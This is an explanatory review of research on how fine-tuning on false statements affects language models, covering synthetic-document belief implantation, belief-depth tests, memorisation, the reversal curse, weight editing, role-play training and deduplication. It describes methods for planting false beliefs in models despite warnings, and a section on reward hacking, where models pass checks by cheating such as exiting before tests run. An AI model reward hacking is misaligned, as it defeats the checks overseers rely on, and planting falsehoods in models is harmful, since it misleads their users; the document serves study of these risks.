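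The transcripts for the Fibonacci claim show this better than the averages do. One task was to repair a trading program that predicted price movements poorly. The request mentioned that small traders' orders seemed to cluster at certain percentage levels, but not the invented theory. The fine-tuned model built the theory into its code and cited Marconi's research. It cited her again when a university committee asked whether finance students should take more psychology or more quantitative methods, and it recommended psychology and neuroscience. When asked to estimate the tuition income of certain graduate programmes, it listed the theory among the reasons for growing demand. A model with directly edited weights received the same three requests and never used the invented research.

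The synthetic documents were all in English, yet the fine-tuned models gave the false version just as often when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. This is hard to explain if the models had only memorized particular English sentences.

*From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, provides contrary evidence. It reports that fine-tuning on articles generalised much less well than fine-tuning on questions and answers, that numbers could be harder to retain than categories, and that models struggled to use new knowledge in multi-step reasoning even after training on similar examples. The cake claim is a number taught through articles, so by these findings the model should have learned it poorly. The quantity and variety of text Slocum and colleagues used for each claim may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the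 Gemini study took the volume of information into account.

### Holding to the claim under pressure

Prompted models did about as well as fine-tuned ones as long as nobody questioned the claim. For example, Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim that Kansas voted 52% to 48% in August 2022 to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected the amendment. After a warning that its fine-tuning had contained something false, the fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model, given the same warning, correctly answered that it had failed. Across all the claims, the warning lowered belief only slightly in fine-tuned models but substantially in prompted ones.

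In another test, the models were given a text that repeated the false result, told that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked to find the error. The prompted model corrected the result, adding that 59% had voted against the amendment. The fine-tuned model made a confused remark about when an abortion ban had taken effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Fine-tuned models usually missed the planted falsehood in this test unless it was among the least plausible.

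In the debates, fine-tuned models often tried to persuade their opponent, Claude 4 Sonnet, with details from the universe context, while prompted models often conceded. But the opponent's arguments weren't always strong. In the Kansas debate, it mainly objected that so narrow a victory could hardly have had such immediate legal effects, which is a weak objection to a false election result. Other tests challenged the false claims more directly. When the researchers raised real facts that were incompatible with a false claim, fine-tuned models generally reconciled the two in some vague way. They also kept many of their false claims in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. Models instructed to pretend that a claim was true were much more likely to drop it in those scenarios, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is some evidence that the fine-tuned models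 weren't just pretending.

Search results had a much larger effect. Belief in the planted claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. Search results that supported the falsehood swayed the original Llama model about as easily, which suggests that an authoritative source in the conversation can override ordinary knowledge as well as planted claims.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated several of these tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned 25 copies on one false fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. They also trained a single model on documents about many different facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag so that the model would learn to accept any fact in the tag. This worked quite well on simple questions about new facts. The share of answers that followed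 the fact without naming the prompt as its source rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. However, the copies trained on a single fact were better at maintaining their fact than this model in one test, where a user first asked the model to reconsider and then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite.

Slocum and colleagues also found that the length of a model's reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in planted false claims. They planted six in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They varied the amount of reasoning by setting a number of steps from 0 to 30, asking for deeper analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forcing an exact length. They always told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. The model changed its position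 partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one trace, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, weighed this against the planted figure of 450°F, and settled on 450°F.

The longest traces in this experiment were about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues also point out that training may never have rewarded models for using their reasoning to question what they already treat as true. The result might not apply to later models that get such training.

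### Why plausible claims take hold more easily

Egregious claims were consistently the exception. Models acted on them less in practical tasks and abandoned them more often under criticism. When the full true and false descriptions were presented side by side, belief in the egregious claims was low, whether the claims had been introduced by prompting or by fine-tuning.

Slocum and colleagues tried to predict which of the 24 claims the model would treat as true after fine-tuning, using only the original model. They had it rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted the outcome only weakly. They then gave it questions with one true and one false option and recorded the log-probability of the false option, normalised across the two options and averaged over the questions. An S-shaped curve fitted to this average explained around 60% of the variation between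 claims on most of the tests (r² near 0.6).

A simplified calculation shows why the starting probability could matter so much. If p is the probability that the model gives the false option, the log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that a given amount of training adds the same amount to the log-odds of any claim:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + shift

Suppose fine-tuning adds 4, an invented figure, to the log-odds of a model asserting a false claim in its answers. A false event that starts at a probability of 0.30 goes from log-odds of −0.85 to 3.15, a probability of 0.96. A false law of physics that starts at 0.001 goes from −6.9 to −2.9, a probability of only 0.05. Real training doesn't shift every claim by the same amount, because surprising words produce larger updates at first, but an implausible claim also needs a much larger shift to become likely.

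The calculation also treats each claim as unrelated to anything else the model has learned. Very little else depends on which tour a golfer joined, but an inverse cube law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits and tides and with nearly every worked problem on gravity. Even 40,000 documents will leave most of that knowledge in place. This probably explains why a model could use the false law to solve a problem, which mainly requires the formula, and then reject it when asked to find the error in a text, which draws on everything else the model has learned about gravity.

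High scores for events after the cutoff overstate the effect of training, because the original model often preferred the false version before any training. Wang and colleagues had picked real events that were newsworthy and surprising, such as President Trump's announcement of the $500 billion Stargate project. Their false version was a $5 billion project called Gateway, which a model that had seen neither may well have rated as more likely. On the open questions about recent events, the two models' scores also cover different sets of questions, because each score counts only the questions that the model answered. The original model declined to answer about half the time, and the fine-tuned one about a fifth of the time.

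### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether warnings on the synthetic documents would prevent this. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that someone had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. A second version also summarized the false story and identified which parts were untrue. A third announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference for the more plausible classes. Notices in synthetic conversations gave the same result.

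When the researchers showed the models the labeled documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the contents as false. Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models still absorbed the claims. Models may not use this ability during training, when their only task is to predict the next word. Or they may register that a document is false and absorb its contents as true anyway. Models would give the same answers after training in either case, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Only one kind of warning, an instruction in training conversations to pretend that the claim was true, also stopped models from absorbing the plausible claims. That result matters more for the third view.

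Other signs of unreliability had just as little effect. The researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous real ones, believable inventions, or none at all, and belief stayed about the same. Rewriting technical passages in everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. They also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing synthetic document fine-tuning before using that method on it, but this didn't weaken the planted beliefs. The original Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written but still learned from them.

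The loss partly explains this. It penalizes the model for predicting "350" where the text has "450", and a notice at the top of the document doesn't lower that penalty. The model could in principle reduce its loss by learning to predict "450" only after such a notice, but it seems to have learned something that also applied without one.

### Larger models

Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models held the claims more firmly on the multiple-choice test and the comparison of full descriptions, even though they know more and might be expected to resist false claims better. Size made little difference on open questions, where scores were already near the maximum. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a limited amount of fine-tuning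 text. They found the same trend in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with the strongest belief in the largest model. They trained these models on synthetic conversations because OpenAI offered no way to train on plain documents.

The procedure may have worked well on Llama partly because the researchers developed it on Llama 3 70B. Gemma, and Qwen 3 without its reasoning mode, sometimes scored about 20% lower on the harder tests. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Sutradhar and Roger, who worked with models of up to 27 billion parameters, expect that false beliefs could become harder to install as models improve, because stronger models have firmer prior knowledge and are better able to notice conflicts with it. The measured trend is in the opposite direction, but the models measured were well below the strongest current ones.

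### Whether the tests measure belief

Some researchers doubt that belief in a language model is a single thing that can be measured. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of the results of Wang and colleagues, treats measurement as the core problem. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that planting a belief does not make it easier to verify. Researchers know what went into the training data, but they have to establish what the model believes with the same methods they would use on any other model, and the answer may still depend on context or reflect role-play.

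Belief depth partly addresses this concern because it combines the results of several tests and doesn't require a yes-or-no verdict. But the tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

Further training is one situation outside the profile. If a model treats a claim as true, the claim should affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic checks without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the checks run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. A known remedy is to tell the model in its prompts during that training that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers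 find and fix weaknesses.

By the usual measures, the model adopted the planted belief. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat. Its average misalignment score over ten measures, where higher is worse, was between 0.37 and 0.55 in the four runs. Models that learned to cheat on the same problems without any training on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The planted belief therefore gave no protection and may have increased misalignment, although the same idea had given protection when it was put in a prompt. In a further experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions did affect what the model became after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a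 new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

The idea that reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and Slocum and colleagues had tested only factual claims and warned that values might behave differently. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to equate a high belief-depth score with knowledge from pretraining, because a model can pass the tests for a belief and then learn from new experience as if it didn't hold that belief.

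Training a model on one false claim can also have unintended effects. Sutradhar and Roger measured how well models separate real things from fictional ones. They had each model complete "Is X real or fictional? It is" for 24 real names and 24 fictional ones, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional names from the average for the real ones, so a perfect score is 1. Models that had each learned a single false fact from synthetic documents lost much of this ability, including for Hogwarts and for made-up names such as the Ondari River, although their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. A smaller study, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, examined models' internal activity for signs that the effects of training had spread to other beliefs. In a model with 3 billion parameters, training shifted related beliefs in the expected direction but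 also shifted unrelated ones that should not have changed. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the related ones didn't always shift much.

### From thousands of documents to a few stray sentences

The main objection to applying these results to accidental errors is how much false text the experiments used. In the standard set-up of Slocum and colleagues, half of the training documents, about 20 million tokens in total, assumed the false claim. Models typically began to adopt a claim only after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 such documents. A fine-tuning set with three mistaken recipes is far below that range.

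The documents also agreed with one another to an unusual degree. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with the universe context and clear, direct statement of the claim did more to implant a belief than realism did. Sutradhar and Roger removed any allusion to the truth from their documents. An ordinary mistake usually appears in one sentence, without a theory to explain it or a history of its discovery, and other texts in the same data may contradict it. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that models resolve such conflicts partly by frequency, in which case a model should favor the 350°F given in hundreds of recipes over the 450°F given in three.

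The false documents came in the last stage of training, and the models were tested without any further training. Evidence from Chang and colleagues on how quickly gains fade suggests that a planted claim should be strongest at that point. Beliefs that survive a four-turn debate might still fade over the next 10,000 steps of training on something else, and these tests can't show whether they do.

The experiments undermine the idea that a model screens out falsehoods as it trains. Explicit warnings, doubtful sources and an obviously artificial style did little to keep models from absorbing plausible false claims. If a stray error leaves a model's answers unchanged, it was probably rare, outnumbered by contrary statements, or hard to reconcile with what the model had already learned. When an error is plausible and no other text contradicts it, only its rarity is likely to keep the model from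 absorbing it. This was the case with the invented disease bixonimania, which only a small number of documents described.

Rarity offers little protection against false statements when a language model writes the fine-tuning data, as in the case of OpenAI's goblins. If that model has a fact wrong, it may repeat the error in thousands of fluent, consistent and differently worded examples. Such a data set would closely resemble the ones Wang, Slocum and their colleagues built on purpose, except that nobody would know which claim to test for.

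## The case that the model keeps the wording without the belief

The third view is that training on a false statement often teaches the model a sentence, or a habit of answering, that hardly connects with the rest of what it has learned. Support for this view comes from a theory of why learning systems memorise, and from experiments in which models stored statements almost perfectly but could not use them.

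### Why good learners memorise errors

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that an accurate learner has to memorise some of its examples, including some that are mistaken. Textbook accounts of machine learning instead treat memorisation as a failure to find the pattern in the data.

His theory concerns classifiers, programs that attach a label to each example, such as "bird" to a photograph. Every class contains many smaller groups (birds in flight, birds half hidden by leaves). Typically a few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called the "long tail". In a data set of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. A one-off may come from a group that makes up about one in n of all cases, in which case the learner will probably meet the group again and benefit from remembering the label. It may also be an oddity that never recurs. A single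 example doesn't reveal which it is, so a learner that ignores all one-offs loses the useful ones too. The learner can't reliably set errors aside either, because according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

Feldman also worked out what ignoring them costs. If k is the number of one-off training examples that the learner still gets wrong after training, then

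expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected value of k)

where τ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. He calculated τ for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of item, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. It comes to about 0.47/50,000, so each one-off that the learner fails to fit costs it about half an error in every 50,000 new cases. One-offs make up about 17% of such a data set. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose own error rate is about 15%.

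Even when some labels are wrong, memorising an example unlike any others in the data helps the learner as long as its label is still the best available guess. Memorising stops helping when the data contain many similar examples, because the learner can work out the right label from those, and memorising a wrong label may do harm.

Applied loosely to text, this separates planted claims that many other documents contradict from planted claims on subjects that few documents cover. Hundreds of recipes give 350°F for cakes, so a good learner gains nothing by retaining a single recipe that says 450°F. But the invented disease bixonimania looked just like a real disease that hardly anyone had written about. A learner that is good at retaining rare truths will also retain rare falsehoods of this sort, which counts against the idea that models simply forget them.

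Feldman's theory is limited here because it deals with labels, while a language model predicts text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first work to test the theory on language tasks, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical data sets. Memorising an example also doesn't mean keeping it separate from everything else. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. The theory therefore explains why a model would keep an odd sentence, but not why the sentence would stay isolated.

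### One odd sentence and many varied documents

A model can keep the wording of a false statement without the belief partly because more than one change to the weights will lower the loss on a single sentence. Suppose a newsletter in the training data says that a certain hotel bakes its cakes at 450°F. The model could predict the figure better by raising the probability of "450" for cakes in general, or by raising it only after the newsletter's words. The general change makes predictions worse on every recipe that gives 350°F, so training on those recipes counteracts it. The narrow change conflicts with nothing else in the data, so it can last as an exception.

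Thousands of differently worded documents would each need a separate exception, whereas one general change lowers the loss on all of them. As a simplification, each update can be split into a shared part, which is the same for every text that states the claim, and a specific part, which depends on the wording. If the shared part has size 1, the specific part has size 10, and the specific parts of differently worded texts point in unrelated directions, then over N such texts the shared parts add up to N, while the specific parts partly cancel and reach only about 10 × √N. If the model instead sees the same sentence N times, the specific parts don't cancel and add up to 10 × N.

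| Encounters | Shared part | Specific part, varied wording | Specific part, same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These figures are invented, and real updates shrink as the model learns to predict the text. Still, the sums suggest that repeating one sentence should mostly strengthen the model's memory of that sentence, while varied text should favour a change the model can use elsewhere.

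### Memorised biographies that questions can't reach

In *Physics of Language Models*, a classic study, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can store information without being able to use it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. The models could answer this second set correctly only by extracting the answers from the biographies.

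With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy given the preceding text, but they averaged 9.7% on questions about the second half of the people. Most of that came from birth dates, which always came right after the name and had 33% accuracy. A larger model with 682 million parameters, trained on every biography 1,350 times, did no better.

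The researchers then varied the training text. Using five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, raised accuracy to 41%. When they also shuffled the sentences, accuracy reached 96.6%. Shuffling alone, with five versions of the same six sentences, gave 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's internal activity at different points in the biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy was about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to 100%. The model had linked the employer to the sentences before it, something like "born on this date, studied at that university, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't trigger that link. In models trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier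 could read the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning may never be able to extract knowledge that a model has memorised word by word, but two of their own results qualify this. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Including varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, also made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one. A commercial model has been trained on many questions and many celebrities before anyone fine-tunes it, so it may do better than these small models with a claim that appears in only one wording.

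Later work with ordinary pretrained models supports this. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters memorise invented facts as bare strings. Each string had a meaningless token between two names, in place of a word like "mother". After 20 epochs, their main test model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the facts. The researchers then trained it for one epoch on 50 of the 100 facts of each kind, using a single phrasing of the question, and accuracy rose to 76%. For facts about authors, eight epochs of training on one fact with one question brought accuracy to about 75%. More rote learning beforehand also improved the results. Accuracy on the author facts after the second stage was 35% when the model had done three epochs of rote learning, and 98% when it had done twenty.

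These strings were easier material than a biography because the answer came almost immediately after the name. The result still matters for testing, because a model might fail every question about a planted claim and then start giving the claim as an answer after further fine-tuning on similar questions, even if the new data never mention it.

### Facts learned in one direction

In the same month, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported a different gap between storing a fact and using it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in some facts and the description in others. They wrote each fact in 30 ways without changing this order, and added other facts in both orders so the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

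When the training text gave the description before the name, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description. For facts that had appeared only with the name first, it almost never produced the name from the description. It also gave the right name no higher log-probability than a name picked at random from the training set, so by this measure training had no detectable effect in the reverse direction. Yet models could easily reverse the original statement when it was in the prompt.

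Later research points to the type of training as a cause. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the problem by also training on text with the word order reversed, except within names and other chosen phrases. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to left-to-right prediction. The models in that work had learned that one relation was the inverse of another, and training on both orders made them about equally accurate in each.

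Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the reversal curse with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then added rephrasings, reversals and other inferences that a language model had generated from the training text. Accuracy on reversals rose almost as high as when the whole data set was in the prompt. Even without the added text, the model could reverse some facts that belonged to a coherent body of knowledge, in this case a hierarchy of invented animals and objects. Other statements in the data may have let it infer the answer indirectly. Since synthetic documents usually embed a false claim in a detailed story, the reversal curse may affect them less than it affected Berglund and colleagues' isolated sentences.

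But a model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored two separate facts rather than one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained a model to write out passages after seeing copies with some words hidden. This raised reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45%, but only if the name was sometimes among the hidden words; otherwise it stayed at 0%. In experiments with simpler artificial facts, the model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse was no more similar than expected if the two were stored separately. A linear classifier given the change in activity from one fact to another could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The researchers note that their methods could have missed a more complicated link between a fact and its reverse.

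The reversal curse supports this section's view less than it first appears to, because it also affects true statements. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Nobody would infer from this that GPT-4 treats the statement "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" as false. A planted claim that the model can recall in only one direction may be no more isolated than much of what it learned in pretraining.

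### Edited answers that fail a forced choice

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, looked for a conflict between a model's edited answers and its original ones. They changed a Llama model's answers to 1,000 questions using three methods that edit weights directly, including AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues had tested. They first checked whether the edited model gave the new answer when it answered freely, then had it choose between the old and new answers, shown side by side.

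| Model | Gives the new answer freely | Chooses the new answer over the old |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model usually gave the new answer, but when given both the old and new answers, it chose the new one hardly more often than an unedited model did. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. AlphaEdit showed no such gap overall, so the effect depends on the method. The new answers in this round were correct. When the researchers then edited in false answers to the same questions, the models chose them 56.6% of the time with AlphaEdit and about 8% with the other two methods.

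One could object that choosing between lettered options is a separate skill, which a thousand edits may have damaged. The models did become more likely to choose "uncertain" after RLEdit and UltraEdit, and AlphaEdit lowered their scores on standard ability tests. Gu and colleagues also used only small models, of at most 8 billion parameters, and a single data set. Editing also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because each edit targets one association and involves no documents that use the fact.

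AlphaEdit succeeds here but did poorly on a different test in Slocum and colleagues' work, where the edited models rarely used a false claim in other tasks. A forced-choice question is still directly about the claim, and a model can pass it without applying the claim to a task involving an oven or a budget.

### Training a model to pretend

Models fine-tuned on synthetic documents mostly absorbed plausible false claims even when every document carried a warning. Slocum and colleagues prevented this by training a model on conversations that each began with a system prompt containing the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend during the conversation that it was true. When they removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not hold the claim, however plausible it was. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents blocked only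 the egregious claims. The model still absorbed the others, though they were weaker on the hardest test.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed whatever part of the model handles role-play and left its ordinary truthful answers alone. Another possible explanation is that a model with the false story in its prompt, and an instruction to follow it, already assigns high probability to the false answers. Its loss on them is then low from the start, so training changes the weights little. One could test between these explanations by restoring the instruction to pretend while leaving out the story. If the model then produced 450°F, it would have retained the claim as part of a role, and a tester asking ordinary questions would have missed it.

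In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, one at a time, on 300 questions answered in character. They then tested it on statements that the character would have accepted but that are false today. For Darwin, one such statement was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They inserted the statement as the model's own reply, responded "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. In addition, they used a truth probe, a classifier trained to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity, and scaled its readings from 0 (typical of false statements) to 1 (typical of true ones).

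For comparison, they trained the same model on harmful medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model taught one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated areas. They also tried a more elaborate form of character training, which starts from a written description of the character's outlook and ends with the model describing itself in that role.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
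|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play on 300 examples | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 examples answered as the character 98.4% of the time when asked about details such as its name and birthplace. When challenged, it often withdrew the false statement while staying in character. It defended true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't backing down from every challenge. By contrast, the model trained on harmful advice defended false statements more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%).

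The rows aren't strictly comparable. The role-play tests used claims that suited each character, while the other model was tested on 390 false statements on 13 subjects. Its probe figure comes from statements that denied or praised historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues did check whether the amount of training explained the difference. With the same number of examples, harmful-advice training still had a larger effect than character training on all three measures.

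Plausibly, the effect of false text depends on whose voice it is in. The model could already portray Darwin, and it can learn to repeat his errors when speaking as him without changing its other answers. The harmful advice was written as the assistant's own reply, with no character to attribute it to. Synthetic documents also lack such a character, since they present a false claim as an ordinary fact about the world. But training a model on errors in a character's voice doesn't reliably confine them to that role. After enough of the deeper character training, the model defended the character's errors about as often as the other model defended its falsehoods.

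### Whether more varied text closes the gap

Defenders of the belief view respond to much of this evidence by arguing that the training text was too uniform. Allen-Zhu and Li's results strongly support this argument, as does O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of repetitive and varied training.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on false claims. They kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of prompts used to generate them, so that the documents ranged from paraphrases of one description to many different document types. Paraphrases alone taught the model to state the claim when asked directly, about as well as more varied documents did. But the model used the claim in less direct tasks much more when the documents were more varied.

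This supports the reply, but it also supports part of the opposing view. If variety makes the difference, then a model fine-tuned on uniform text does tend to learn claims that it can state but seldom applies, and a tester who asks only direct questions can't distinguish these from claims the model also applies.

Variety also has to be of the right kind. Berglund and colleagues' 30 paraphrases per fact didn't help models recall the facts in reverse, because every paraphrase kept the same order. Shuffling sentences helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models because it stopped the facts from always appearing in the same order. Variety doesn't explain the result of training a model to pretend, since those conversations came from much the same process as the ones that had successfully planted false claims but had a different instruction at the top.

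The reply is weaker for accidental errors, since nobody deliberately varies them. A wrong figure that appears in one document, or that websites copy word for word, comes with the same phrasing and neighbouring sentences each time. If the model keeps it at all, these experiments suggest it will most likely keep it as a completion for that passage. A mistake that many people make independently, such as a popular misconception, appears in different words and settings, so there is much less reason to expect the model to keep only the wording.

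## How repetition, deduplication and training length change retention

A wrong cake temperature, such as 450°F, can reach a model as one sentence in one recipe, as the same sentence on a thousand websites, or in thousands of articles that each word it differently. The three views lead to different predictions. On the dilution view, the single sentence should leave almost no trace. On the belief view, thousands of varied articles should make the model treat 450°F as correct. On the third view, a thousand copies should strengthen the model's memory of that sentence and do little else. Developers also change the amount and form of the text before training, mostly by removing duplicates, so what happens to a false claim depends partly on the removal method.

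### How deduplication works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two methods for removing repeated text, and other developers have since adopted both kinds. One method finds exact copies. It joins all the documents into one long sequence and lists every suffix, meaning every stretch of text from some position to the end. It then sorts the list alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, as with "ana" and "anana", so the program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours in one pass down the list. Wherever two neighbours begin with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document.

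If a 60-token paragraph recommending 450°F appears word for word on many websites, this method deletes the extra copies. But if each site has changed a word near the middle, no two copies share a run of more than about 30 tokens, so the method keeps them all.

The other method looks for documents that are nearly the same, and removes them whole. It treats each document as the set of all its five-token runs and measures how far two sets overlap with the Jaccard index:

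Jaccard index = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either document)

Comparing every pair in a large collection would take far too long. The program therefore uses a shortcut called MinHash, which summarises each document as a signature of 9,000 numbers. The numbers come from a calculation in which two documents agree at any one position with a probability roughly equal to their Jaccard index, s. The program splits the signature into 450 groups of 20 and looks at a pair more closely only if at least one whole group matches:

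probability of a closer look = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450

In the closer comparison, the program counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It divides this count by the length of the longer document and subtracts the result from 1 to get the edit similarity. It treats pairs above 0.8 as duplicates, groups linked pairs into clusters and removes the surplus documents from each cluster.

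The table applies these formulas to two 100-token documents that are identical except for a few replaced tokens, spaced well apart. Each document has 96 five-token runs, and each replacement changes five of them.

| Tokens replaced | Jaccard index | Probability of a closer look | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | almost 100% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 9% | 0.96 |
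| 10 | 0.32 | almost 0% | 0.90 |

With ten tokens replaced, the documents would still count as duplicates under the final test, but the program almost never reaches that test. Changing every tenth word is enough to get a false recipe past both filters.

### What removing copies does to verbatim memory

Lee and colleagues found that one 61-word sentence of wedding advice appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Near-duplicates made up about 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in a collection of news articles, where the same agency report often ran on several sites.

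"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, one with near-duplicates removed and one with exact duplicates removed. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and a token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that appears in the training data. After one epoch, 1.926% of the original model's tokens were copied, compared with less than a tenth of that share after near-duplicate removal (0.189%) and exact removal (0.138%). A second epoch raised the shares slightly in the deduplicated models, to 0.264% and 0.168%, as one would expect if another pass over the data acts as a second copy of it.

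In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how copying depends on the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether the most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of repeats added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages completed. For a rough comparison, they also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

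Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on Lee's models. Among passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained on exactly deduplicated data had memorised 1.2%, against 3.6% for the model trained on the original. But the benefit disappeared for passages with more than about 100 repeats, and passages with at least 408 were memorised more than any others. They suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to use an imperfect definition of a duplicate. A passage copied hundreds of times has usually picked up small changes, and deduplication misses many of the changed versions.

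These results are old and come from small models, and larger models in the same experiments memorised more at any given number of repeats, but the findings are still relevant to planted claims. When a few websites copy a wrong figure from one another, deduplication reduces the model's encounters with it to about one per epoch, and a single encounter rarely produces verbatim memory. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* likewise reports that a model needs a non-trivial number of repetitions to memorise a passage verbatim, although better-trained models memorise more of what researchers insert. Deduplication may hardly reduce the number of encounters with a hoax that hundreds of people have passed around with small changes.

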